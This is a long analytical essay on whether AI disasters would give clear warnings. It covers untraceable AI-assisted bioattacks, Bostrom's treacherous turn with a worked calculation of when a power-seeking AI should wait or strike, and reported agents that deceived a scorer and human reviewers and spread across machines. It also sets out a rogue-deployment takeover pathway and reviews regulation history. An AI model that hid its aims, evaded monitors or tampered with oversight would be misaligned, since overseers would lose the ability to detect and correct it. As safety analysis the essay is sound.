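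The companies keep flagged chats longest, but a chat that helped an attacker is more likely to be one the filter missed, because the filter would probably have blocked the answer if it had flagged the chat. Thirty days is also short compared with the time an attack would take to prepare. Participants in the 2025 trial had eight weeks and a ready-made laboratory, and nearly all of them failed.

A court can stop the deletion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to retain deleted ChatGPT conversations following court order* (2025) reports that a court made OpenAI keep many chats that users had deleted. But such an order preserves only what still exists when the company receives it, and a judge would need a reason to issue it.

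An attacker could also spread the work over several accounts and several companies' models, so no single record looks alarming. OpenAI acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone looks at many interactions together. Resellers make this harder because the name on an account may not help investigators identify who typed the question. One account in Anthropic's September report turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

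If the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer would have no record at all.

Finally, a company might find the record and keep quiet about it. Nobody else would know about the conversation, and disclosing it could lead to lawsuits, new regulation and public anger. Google waited about two months to confirm its model's break-ins, even though they had harmed nobody. Companies sometimes disclose such things voluntarily, as Anthropic did when it published its five biological cases, but none of those cases had led to an outbreak.

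Anthropic has started to put an invisible watermark in the text its latest models write, and law enforcement agencies can apply to use the detector. If police found a written plan, the watermark could show that Claude had probably helped write it. The watermark contains no information about the user, and an attacker who rewrote the plan in their own words would probably remove it.

### One attack, followed for five years

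In one hypothetical case, a man with some training in biology spends ten months preparing an attack. He begins with an ordinary chatbot account and deletes each conversation afterward. A safety filter flags two of them. After the chatbot refuses several requests, he switches to an open-weight model on his own laptop. Three months later he releases a virus in a large city and tells nobody. The virus eventually kills 150,000 people.

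After a week, doctors have noticed a cluster of unusual infections and laboratories have sequenced the virus's genome. A few scientists think it looks odd, and others reply that natural viruses often do. Officials are busy finding hospital beds. Nobody has asked an AI company for anything, and the chats the man deleted are gone, except for the two the filter flagged.

After a year, most specialists believe that someone engineered the virus. They disagree about whether it leaked from a laboratory or someone released it deliberately, and two governments are accusing each other. Investigators have asked the AI companies to search their records. The man's provider has found his two flagged chats among thousands of others on similar subjects, but neither mentions the city or a plan, so the company cannot connect them with the outbreak. It tells investigators in good faith that it has found no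 evidence its model was involved.

After five years, an official inquiry concludes that the release was probably deliberate, though some of its members dissent. The text of the flagged chats has passed its two-year retention limit. If nobody obtained an order to preserve it, only a pair of safety scores remains, which show that a filter flagged something but not what it was. The inquiry says it cannot rule out that AI played a role. By then companies have released several more generations of models, so the warning may have come too late even if people now believe it.

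Finding the man's conversations with the model would change this. Suppose that in the fourth month his sister becomes suspicious and calls the police, who seize his laptop. Many programs for running open-weight models save conversations on the user's machine, so investigators find months of questions and answers next to his notes and receipts. They can see where he got stuck and which answer helped him. Within a year they could have a case that most sceptics would accept, even though the model's developer has no records of his use.

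### Would a pandemic slow AI down or speed it up?

Even if everyone agreed that AI had helped to cause a pandemic, they might respond by using more AI. People already expect it to speed up the development of drugs and vaccines, and doctors and officials would surely use it during the emergency. Campaigning against AI development would be hard while AI was helping to design the vaccine. Governments would also have little attention for AI policy, while developers might continue working on the next models much as before.

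Fear of AI-enabled biological attacks is already bringing money and official support, on a small scale, to the companies that build the models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab has the sensible aims of preventing people from using AI to make biological weapons and speeding up research into medicines and vaccines. Governments did little to prevent the next pandemic after COVID-19, which had no proven link to AI.

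A confession or seized records could still make the link to AI too plain to ignore, and an attacker who wanted publicity might name the chatbot in a manifesto. An earlier biological attack came to light in a similar way. In 1984, 751 people in a small Oregon town fell ill with food poisoning, and health officials first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant workers. A year later, the leader of a nearby religious commune accused some of his own followers of causing the outbreak deliberately, and investigators found matching bacteria in the commune's laboratory.

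A clear link would make people angrier at AI companies, but it would also point them towards a fairly narrow solution. Volz reports that Weber responded to the September cases by calling for advanced biological tools to be limited to trusted researchers. Companies have begun to do this. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the company's most capable model for biology. After an attack, governments might make such limits compulsory and perhaps ban the release of some open-weight models. These measures could save many lives, but they only restrict who can use a model, so a company could obey all of them while building more capable systems. The attack would show people the danger of misuse but could easily leave them unconvinced about loss of control.

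### How far this supports premise 4

Pandemics are infrequent and hard to trace to AI, so they fit premise 4 better than cyberattacks do. Forecasters consider them unlikely in any given year, and investigators could spend years trying to determine whether an outbreak was deliberate before they examined a chatbot's records.

The premise is much less convincing for plots and small attacks. These are probably more likely than an AI-enabled pandemic, because most people who try to make and spread a dangerous disease will fail, as Aum did. They are also easier to investigate. If police arrest a suspect while the evidence is fresh, they may be able to question the suspect and search a computer, and they don't have to trace the start of a worldwide outbreak. The first clear case of AI-enabled biological misuse could therefore involve few deaths or none, if the evidence of intent is much better than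 in the cases Anthropic found.

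## Would a misaligned AI show itself early?

Someone planning a biological attack has to obtain materials and may confide in a relative, so the police have some chance of catching them early. According to premise 3, a misaligned AI that could make an unmistakable attempt to take power would give people no such chance, because it would wait until it could succeed. If so, nobody will ever see a failed takeover, which would be the clearest warning.

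### The case for silence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this behaviour in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the "treacherous turn". An AI whose aims differ from its makers' cooperates while it is weak, and turns on them only when it is strong enough to win. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI with long-term aims benefits from staying in use, because it may have far more influence later than it has now.
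2. If it tries to seize power and fails, people will retrain it, restrict it or delete it, and it will lose those later chances.
3. It therefore does better to behave well until an attempt is likely to succeed.
4. A more capable AI is better at telling which attempts people would catch, so visible attempts should become rarer as AI improves, even if developers have fixed nothing.

Step 4 is the most troubling because people would naturally see a fall in incidents as progress. In Bostrom's scenario, driverless vehicles and military drones cause fewer accidents as they get smarter, so engineers conclude that smarter AI is safer. Their conclusion holds for every system they have tested so far, but it fails once a misaligned system is clever enough to behave well on purpose.

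In section 6.2 of his report, Carlsmith adds that the period of visible attempts could be very short. To seek power, an AI has to understand what power would let it do, which may take much the same understanding as knowing what would happen if it got caught. An AI could therefore learn to hide its ambitions soon after it acquired them, even if overall AI progress was gradual.

A deceptive model behaves well in training because it has worked out that this will stop developers from changing its aims. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who has worked on such models, wrote in 2020 that by default he expected no warning shot from one. Another researcher disagreed and thought AI systems would probably do obvious harm in the real world first.

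On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that danger doesn't grow in proportion to intelligence. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, they say, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. They think there may be no stage at which an AI does something unambiguously alarming while it is still too weak to be a threat, but they write that it is hard to predict whether more alarming events will come.

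### What an AI would need in order to wait

The argument applies only to an AI with long-term aims. As Carlsmith points out, an AI that cares only about the next few hours has much less reason to deceive people for a later gain, although a very capable one could still do a lot of harm in that time.

Even an AI with long-term aims has a reason to wait only if something that shares those aims will exist later. Developers retrain and replace their models, and waiting gains the AI nothing if the next version has different aims. An AI whose aims carry over to new versions loses little by being replaced and can be very patient.

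The AI also has to judge its chances of success accurately. This is harder than knowing its own abilities, because the outcome depends on defences it may not be able to see, including monitoring by other AI systems.

A company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a single copy that acts too early could alert people to the rest. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a 2026 podcast interview with one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, Patel suggests that copies with similar instructions are so alike that they are "like one guy", which would make it easier for them all to wait. But copies working on different tasks see different evidence, and could reach different conclusions about whether to act yet.

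Finally, the AI needs enough time. Its position could get worse if people improve their security or a rival AI with other aims gets ahead of it.

### Waiting or acting: a worked example

Suppose an AI cares only about whether it eventually takes power. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability p. If it waits, it will later have a better chance, q, but there is a probability r that developers first replace it with a model that has different aims. Acting now is the better choice when

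p > (1 − r) × q

and the two choices are equally good when

r = 1 − p ÷ q

If an AI has a 5% chance of success now and a 60% chance later, it should wait unless the chance that it will be replaced before then is above about 92%.

| Chance of success now | Chance of success later | Break-even chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 92% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% |

The first row supports premise 3 less strongly than it seems to, because the risk of replacement grows with each release the AI waits through. Suppose each new release has a 50% chance of replacing the AI. If it has to wait through three releases, it has a 12.5% chance of lasting that long and a 7.5% chance of taking power, so waiting is still slightly better than acting now. If it has to wait through four, its chance of taking power falls to 3.75%, so acting now is better.

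An AI that acts for this reason will usually fail. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 19 out of 20 would fail, and each failure could be the kind of strong warning shot that premise 3 rules out.

The AI's choice in this example also depends heavily on whether aims carry over from one version to the next. If there is an even chance that the replacement shares the AI's aims, and the replacement would be just as likely to succeed, waiting gives at least a 30% chance of success even when replacement is certain, so the AI should wait. It will also be more patient if it gets some of what it wants by cooperating, since it would lose that too if an attempt failed.

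### Why an attempt might come too soon

The example assumes that the AI knows its odds. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of success now when the true figure is 5%, it will act when the chance of replacement is above about 17%, rather than above about 92%. This kind of mistake is plausible because AI abilities are uneven. A model could be brilliant at breaking into computers but poor at predicting how people will respond, so it might take over a data centre without realising that staff could cut the power.

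Slow progress would provide more opportunities for such mistakes. The researcher Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic. If a thousand AI systems each had a 0.1% chance of making a premature attempt, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one attempt would be 63%. But a thousand copies of one model are not independent, because they might all make the same mistake or all avoid it.

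AI systems could also cause large-scale harm without any plan to take power. If thousands of copies share a flaw, they may all do the same harmful thing at about the same time, which could look like a coordinated attack. This would be alarming, and it could happen even if every AI that wanted power was still waiting to act. The event might be ambiguous, though, because sceptics could accept that AI did the damage and still argue, perhaps correctly, that it was a fault and not part of a wider plan.

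### How the OpenAI agents behaved

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are weak evidence against the argument that a misaligned AI would stay silent, because they were not the kind of AI it describes. An agent trying to pass a test before its computing budget runs out has no reason to spend years appearing harmless. The agents also seem to have thought very little about people. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and the agent did not try in any of them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, says in Patel's interview that the agents that took over OpenAI's research cluster were so noisy afterwards that security staff soon shut them down.

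The agents put much more effort into deceiving the automated scorer, but they sometimes also deceived people who were directly in their way. One agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a note describing it as a temporary diagnostic test. Another considered not posting a method on the message board until it had finished using it, partly because other agents might rush to use it and cause someone to fix the flaw.

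Cotra suspects that if the ExploitGym paper had described human reviewers, the agents would have tried just as hard to fool them. The same models work as chatbots and can reason well about people. She imagines them reading staff messages on Slack to see whether anyone had noticed them, and telling each other to slow down if someone had. This is plausible, but nobody can test it on the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI has withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

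The agents pursued scores rather than power for its own sake, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 also had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. An AI produced these figures by reading the transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. The figures fit a long-standing prediction that AI systems with very different aims will seek the same kinds of resources, because access and computing power are useful for almost any aim.

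Some agents faced a small version of the choice between waiting and acting. One was about to submit its work and had planned to test a new way of cheating. It estimated that the test would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have a 20% chance of ruining its submission, so it cancelled the test. Others, typically with little budget left, took the risk. One of them tried to force its computing environment to restart and produced no further output. The agents that took the risk are the closest real evidence that an AI facing replacement might accept poor odds, but they were risking a test score, and some already thought they had failed.

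The agents also made serious errors of judgement. They attacked a company to learn how to get past a check that did not exist. One agent predicted a wave of restarts from very little data and told its peers to prepare, but the prediction soon proved wrong. Such uneven abilities make it easier to imagine an AI attempting something bigger before it could succeed.

The evidence on coordination is mixed. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 471* that the agents' cooperation scared him most, because he worries that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than humans. But in the transcripts, agents ignored each other's requests to hold off, and one accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody had wanted. The agents were good at recruiting each other but hardly tried to stay quiet, which a secret plan would also require.

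So far there is little sign of the decline in visible misbehaviour that step 4 predicts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. The decline may begin only when AI systems become more aware of the people watching them.

### Cotra's assessment

Cotra's own conclusion is much more alarming than the joint report she helped write. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her saying the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the reward hacking that researchers knew about six months earlier, and by "takeover" she meant one that begins inside an AI company.

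She mainly compares what the agents were trying to do. In the interview, she says that a typical cheat a year earlier, such as editing the tests that an agent's code had to pass, took minutes. The most ambitious cases METR had previously reported lasted hours. The OpenAI agents worked together for about five days on projects that could have taken weeks. This is relevant to premise 3 because an AI has more reason to wait if its plans extend further ahead.

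She expects that one more jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a "rogue deployment", in which they run on a company's own computers without the company's knowledge. They could recruit each new model as it was trained, or tamper with its training data, and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they could come to control the company, and eventually seize power from governments that depended on its systems. In late August 2026, she thought the most advanced agents would probably be capable of the first step, a rogue deployment, within six months, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

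The agents may have come closer to the first step than the public record shows. The independent investigation did not cover their takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. Platformer quotes Patel as saying the public evidence is consistent with the agents having set up a lasting rogue deployment at OpenAI, or even having copied out their own weights, though he doubts that they did. At Hugging Face, the agents had built a self-restarting group of processes across 11 machines, and Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters.

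Cotra also thinks this attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" for loss of control. The agents could do something extraordinary but barely tried to hide it from people. Later agents may pay more attention to people, perhaps because developers train them using human judgements. They may also do their damage entirely inside an AI company, where outsiders would never hear of it. This attack became public because the agents broke into another company, a step she thinks wasn't very important to their aims. Even if someone investigated the next incident, the agents might have corrupted the logs, or might no longer reason in readable English.

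This way of staying hidden assumes less about the AI than Bostrom's, which needs a patient schemer that has wanted power from the start. Agents that only want to pass a test would have a reason to hide from people as soon as they learned that people might stop them.

### The objections

Several critics object to describing the agents as if they had minds. Olson (2026) argues in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that words such as "wanting" bring in assumptions about sentience, and that the real danger is inadequate safeguards. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and would prefer an account closer to an air-crash report than to Patel's dramatic one. Heidy Khlaaf says on AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomy or intent is convenient for OpenAI because it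 excuses poor engineering while making the models look powerful.

They have a point about the language, since words like "sacrifice" make it easy to imagine feelings for which there is no evidence. But Cotra's argument doesn't depend on such language. It requires only that the software chooses actions it predicts will raise its score, and that these can include deceiving whoever is checking. She defends words like "motive" on the grounds that the agents made detailed plans and backup plans to fool the scorer. Khlaaf is probably right that better engineering would have prevented the attack, but Cotra's scenario also depends on poor engineering, since a rogue deployment could last only if the company failed to notice it.

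Klonick, writing in Lawfare, suspects that OpenAI was advertising its models. She calls this pattern "criti-hype", the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims. Her suspicion is a good reason to be careful with OpenAI's account of its own models. It is a weaker objection to Cotra's assessment, which came a month after the article. Cotra works for an outside organisation that took no payment for the investigation.

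Nobody has defined the scale for her 50% figure, which is a more basic problem. The figure is not the probability of a takeover, and knowing that AI is halfway there reveals little about how hard the other half would be. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with the moon weakens her figure, because if danger doesn't rise in proportion to ability, there may be no meaningful halfway point. The figure is best read as a measure of how much one well-informed person changed her mind.

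A rogue deployment would also need computing power, which is expensive and scarce, so a company might notice that some was missing. Cotra answers that 100 to 10,000 agents might use only a small fraction of a large company's supply. That seems reasonable after a summer in which more than a thousand agents used a forbidden message board for days, but a company that had just been through this would presumably watch more closely.

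The claim that this may be the clearest warning shot is harder to assess, because it depends on incidents that haven't happened yet. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complicated, tightly connected systems are bound to produce. If the term fits, more such accidents should follow, and some could be just as visible. Platformer reports that every model AISI tested in a recent study tried to cheat at least some of the time, so behavior that could lead to more accidents was widespread among the models tested. Cotra herself accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice a rogue deployment.

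Premise 3 is therefore convincing for an AI that has long-term aims, knows its odds of success and expects to survive, but it is too strong as a claim about every AI able to make an unmistakable attempt. Systems that are less patient or that misjudge their odds may come first, and some could make attempts that fail visibly. But if visible incidents become rarer, that alone won't show whether developers have fixed the problem or the AIs have learned to hide it.

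## How much harm has moved governments before

People who expect no action on AI until somebody dies often say that safety rules are written in blood. The history of other technologies is one way to test Premise 1, which applies much the same idea to AI. The times below run from the event, or from the discovery of the danger, to the rule.

| Case | Deaths | When people agreed on the cause | Rule that followed | Time taken |
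|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, 1912 | About 1,500 | Within days | Treaty requiring lifeboat space for everyone aboard | 21 months |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | More than 100 | Within days of the first reports | US law requiring evidence of safety before a drug goes on sale | 8 months |
| Thalidomide, 1961 | Thousands of babies, very few of them American | About four years after sales began | US law requiring proof that drugs work | 11 months |
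| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Within months | US rules on emergency planning | 17 months |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | None that anyone could identify | Around the time of the treaty | Montreal Protocol | 28 months |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | None in the grounding | At once | US law on tankers and oil spills | 17 months |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 15 to 35 million | The virus within weeks, its origin never | International agreement with a central part unfinished | Over five years |

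### Deaths that led to rules

In 1937 a Tennessee drug company, Massengill, wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors used against streptococcal infections. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). It shipped the first bottles in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa that patients were dying, and its laboratory soon found the poison.

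Selling a toxic drug was legal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the agency would have had no power to recover it.

A bill to replace the old drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. After the deaths, Congress strengthened and passed the bill, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. The law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

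Badly regulated drugs had killed people before the elixir. The head of the FDA said at the time that dinitrophenol had killed and blinded people for years, and that cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. Neither drug had led Congress to act. The elixir deaths, by contrast, all occurred within about two months and came from one company's product.

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide, and thousands of them died. Doctors didn't establish the link until late 1961, partly because the babies were born months after their mothers took the drug.

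Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve thalidomide, so American officials counted only 17 affected babies. Yet Congress passed a major drug law in October 1962, while West Germany, which had far more victims, did not pass a comprehensive one until 1976. The United States moved faster largely because Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill before Congress. The law's best-known requirement, that companies prove their drugs work, wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative.

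Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because of the 1938 law. Ballentine credits that law with saving the country from a greater tragedy, which makes the elixir disaster about as close as history comes to a successful warning shot. The law helped because Congress had written a general rule. A ban on diethylene glycol in medicines would have prevented a second poisoning of the same kind, but it would not have given Kelsey grounds to delay thalidomide.

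The sinking of the *Titanic* was much easier to interpret. The ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people aboard. That was still more than British law required, because the rules dated from 1894 and nobody had updated them for ships that large. Once the survivors had landed, it was obvious that ships needed lifeboat space for everyone aboard.

### Rules that came without deaths

The grounding of the *Exxon Valdez* suggests that a disaster can move a government without killing anyone. Congress had failed for fourteen years to pass a law on oil spills, and according to Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage over the visible damage ended the deadlock. Most people would still consider the spill a grave event, so the case counts against the saying about blood more than against premise 1.

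At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the cooling water. A presidential commission explained this within seven months, and regulators then required better emergency planning. But Birkland finds that the accident produced less concrete results than the oil spill, because its effects were intangible and people were already divided over nuclear power. A student's summary of his book on MIT OpenCourseWare adds that it had an effect only because the country already had a powerful anti-nuclear movement.

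The ozone layer is the best counterexample to premise 1. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, when the damage was still mostly a prediction. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut CFC production roughly in half. They later strengthened the treaty to phase CFCs out.

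When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists were still collecting the measurements that would settle what had caused the ozone hole. Nobody could identify anyone killed by ozone loss. Drollette, an editor at the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls the protocol probably the best example of countries cooperating to solve a common problem.

The negotiators did have advantages. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, those companies could develop substitutes, and governments had already agreed in 1985 on a framework for negotiations. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, so a country gained less by staying out.

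### Vast harm and little prevention

COVID-19 killed far more people than all the other events in the table combined. Governments responded on an enormous scale, with lockdowns, economic support and vaccines that arrived within a year. They did much less to prevent the next pandemic. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement, but they put off the part about how countries share both dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. The United States was leaving the organisation and took no part in the final talks.

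After Covid-19, governments largely failed to restrict research that makes viruses more dangerous, which is the clearest example of a missed opportunity. Some biosecurity experts had warned for years that a virus leaked from such work could start a pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that even a small chance that a leak had just killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few scientists conduct. In August 2025 they wrote that the work continued largely unrestricted worldwide, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. They suspect that the pandemic may have made the problem harder to address by politicising it further.

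During the COVID-19 pandemic, broad agreement that a virus was killing people was enough to develop a vaccine. But people disagreed about whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory, and so about how to prevent another pandemic, because the two origins would call for different rules.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in 1984 that fits much of this. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues summarise it in *During Disaster* (2021). Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams that run mostly separately:

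- The problem stream contains the troubles competing for officials' attention.
- The policy stream contains proposals that people have put forward as solutions.
- The politics stream contains the national mood, the pressure from interest groups and the balance of parties in government.

When the streams come together, a policy window opens, and advocates can get their proposal onto a crowded agenda. In 1937 the poisonings were the problem, the stalled bill was the policy, and the public outcry changed the politics. An event directly supplies only the problem, though it may also change the politics.

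Birkland's focusing events, the sudden and harmful kind described earlier, are one way for a problem to get attention. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much effect one will have. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he found that such events can lead interest groups to mobilise, and that groups often try to expand or contain the issue afterwards. So an industry that opposes new rules may use the same period of attention to argue that nothing needs to change.

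DeLeo and colleagues judge that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event because it built up over weeks, experts had expected something like it, and it struck everywhere. Writing only a year into the pandemic, they found that it had dominated the news and Congress but produced little learning about future outbreaks. They also note that school shootings repeatedly get attention but seldom lead to new laws, because rival groups each promote their own account of the problem.

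People can use a policy window to push whatever proposal they have ready, even if it is bad or addresses a different problem. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq was largely unrelated to the attacks. The attacks also led to changes in aviation security around the world.

### Near misses can make people less careful

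Another disadvantage of a harmless event is that it may reassure people. Dillon and Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, along with NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure or a lucky near miss. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as well as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one whose mission failed.

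In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin found a similar effect in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), where people who knew about a near miss bought less flood insurance. Specialists in risk and natural disasters did the same.

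How the event is described matters, however. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling.

Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios. *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) reports a different result from an experiment with real money. The 160 participants could insure themselves against one losing field on an 18-field roulette wheel. After the wheel stopped right next to that field, buyers competing in a market offered slightly more for insurance, but people who valued the insurance without a market showed no significant change. However, everyone could see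 the odds, so they learned nothing about the risk from a near-loss, whereas people who hear about a real near miss usually don't know how likely the disaster was.

When the odds of disaster are unknown, harmless near misses are reasonable grounds for some reassurance. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after foam debris hit it during launch, and seven astronauts died. Foam had struck on at least seven earlier launches without disaster, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Suppose an engineer first thought it equally likely that each strike carried a 1% or a 20% risk of destroying the shuttle. After seven harmless strikes, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the higher figure is right from 50% to about 18%, but the estimated risk from the next strike is still about 4.5%, which is far too high to ignore.

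The nuclear industry also had a near miss, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. The same kind of valve stuck open as at Three Mile Island, and operators there also cut back the cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they caught the problem in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned that it could happen again, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. This fits premise 2, since people who could have learned from a harmless fault mostly carried on as before.

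### Did the death toll do the work?

Seven famous cases can't establish a pattern, but these suggest that the amount of harm did not do much by itself to move governments. The deadliest event led to some of the weakest prevention, and a danger with no known victims led to one of the strongest treaties.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the floods, storms and other natural disasters that 85 countries suffered between 2007 and 2011 with later changes in their policies for reducing disaster risk. Neither the number of disasters nor the number of deaths was generally associated with better policy. Australia's death toll was well above its long-term average and Canada's was below, yet neither country's policy scores changed much.

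This result also calls for caution, because governments assessed their own progress, a few years may be too short for a major reform, and storms have no manufacturer to regulate. It still casts doubt on whether deaths reliably lead to prevention.

The saying about blood survives partly because of how people choose examples. They start with a rule and look for the disaster behind it, so they miss disasters that changed nothing, such as the cinchophen deaths, which few people remember. Suppose 1,000 deadly accidents lead to 50 rules, and another 10 rules come about without any deaths. Then 83% of the rules followed deaths, but only 5% of the accidents produced a rule. People can also overlook a rule that followed a harmless fault and then prevented an accident, because the story is dull.

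The successes differed from the failures mostly in conditions that existed before the event or soon after it. In the successes, people agreed on a cause that a rule could address, though in the ozone case a strong suspicion was enough. They could also identify who had to change, whether that was Massengill, Exxon or a few chemical companies. In both American drug cases and the *Exxon Valdez* case, legislators already had a bill, which probably explains much of the speed. A prepared remedy isn't sufficient, since experts had proposals for safer virus research before COVID-19. Deaths seem to have helped mainly by drawing attention, which oil on a beach or fear of skin cancer could also do.

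### Where AI differs

As with CFCs, a small number of companies make the most capable AI systems and governments know who they are, which helps with regulation. But CFC makers could sell a substitute, while a company that gives up on more capable AI has no equivalent product. A treaty would probably need something like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions to reduce what competitors gain by staying out.

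Governments would also have less time to respond to an AI incident. Even the 1938 law took eight months, although a bill was already written. AI developers can release more than one new generation of models in that time, so a rule about the model that caused an incident could be out of date before it took effect.

The larger difference is that an AI catastrophe might look quite unlike the warning shot that came before it. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that American investigators study each air crash so thoroughly that fatal accidents happen less than once in 20 million flight hours. Aviation could improve this way because each crash killed a limited number of people and resembled others that engineers wanted to prevent. Legislators who wanted only to prevent a repeat of an AI warning shot could succeed and still leave the greater danger unaddressed.

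## What the 2026 incidents changed

The fastest law in those historical cases, the American drug law of 1938, took eight months. OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, so by early December legislators had only had four and a half months to respond. It is too soon to conclude that no law will follow, but enough time has passed to see who reacted and how strongly.

| Response | Date | Force and latest stage |
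|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Proposal, in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Proposal, in a House committee while one sponsor rewrites it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Late July | Request from nearly 1,400 AI company employees |
| Letters to OpenAI from a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general | 3 August | Demands for a briefing and for OpenAI to preserve data |
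| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | 12 September | Voluntary promise |
| Bill to pause advanced AI | September | Proposal |
| Lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack | 29 September | Filed, and could lead to a binding court order |
| White House accord | 29 September | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |

None of the new safety standards in the table is binding yet.

### Bills, letters and a hearing

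Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a powerful AI system. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, ten deaths or $100 million in damage could trigger such an order. So could an AI system that sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights, even if no one had died.

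However, the bill might not cover the incident that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and it applies to systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and most of them were copies of an unreleased model. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he will be in a better position to try again, because House Democrats elected him to their leadership in November and will control the House from January.

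The FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors introduced on the same day, would require developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept independent review. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that most of these requirements were already in a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released on 4 June. They therefore predate the incident, as the drug bill predated the one in 1937, although the act's timing makes it look like another response.

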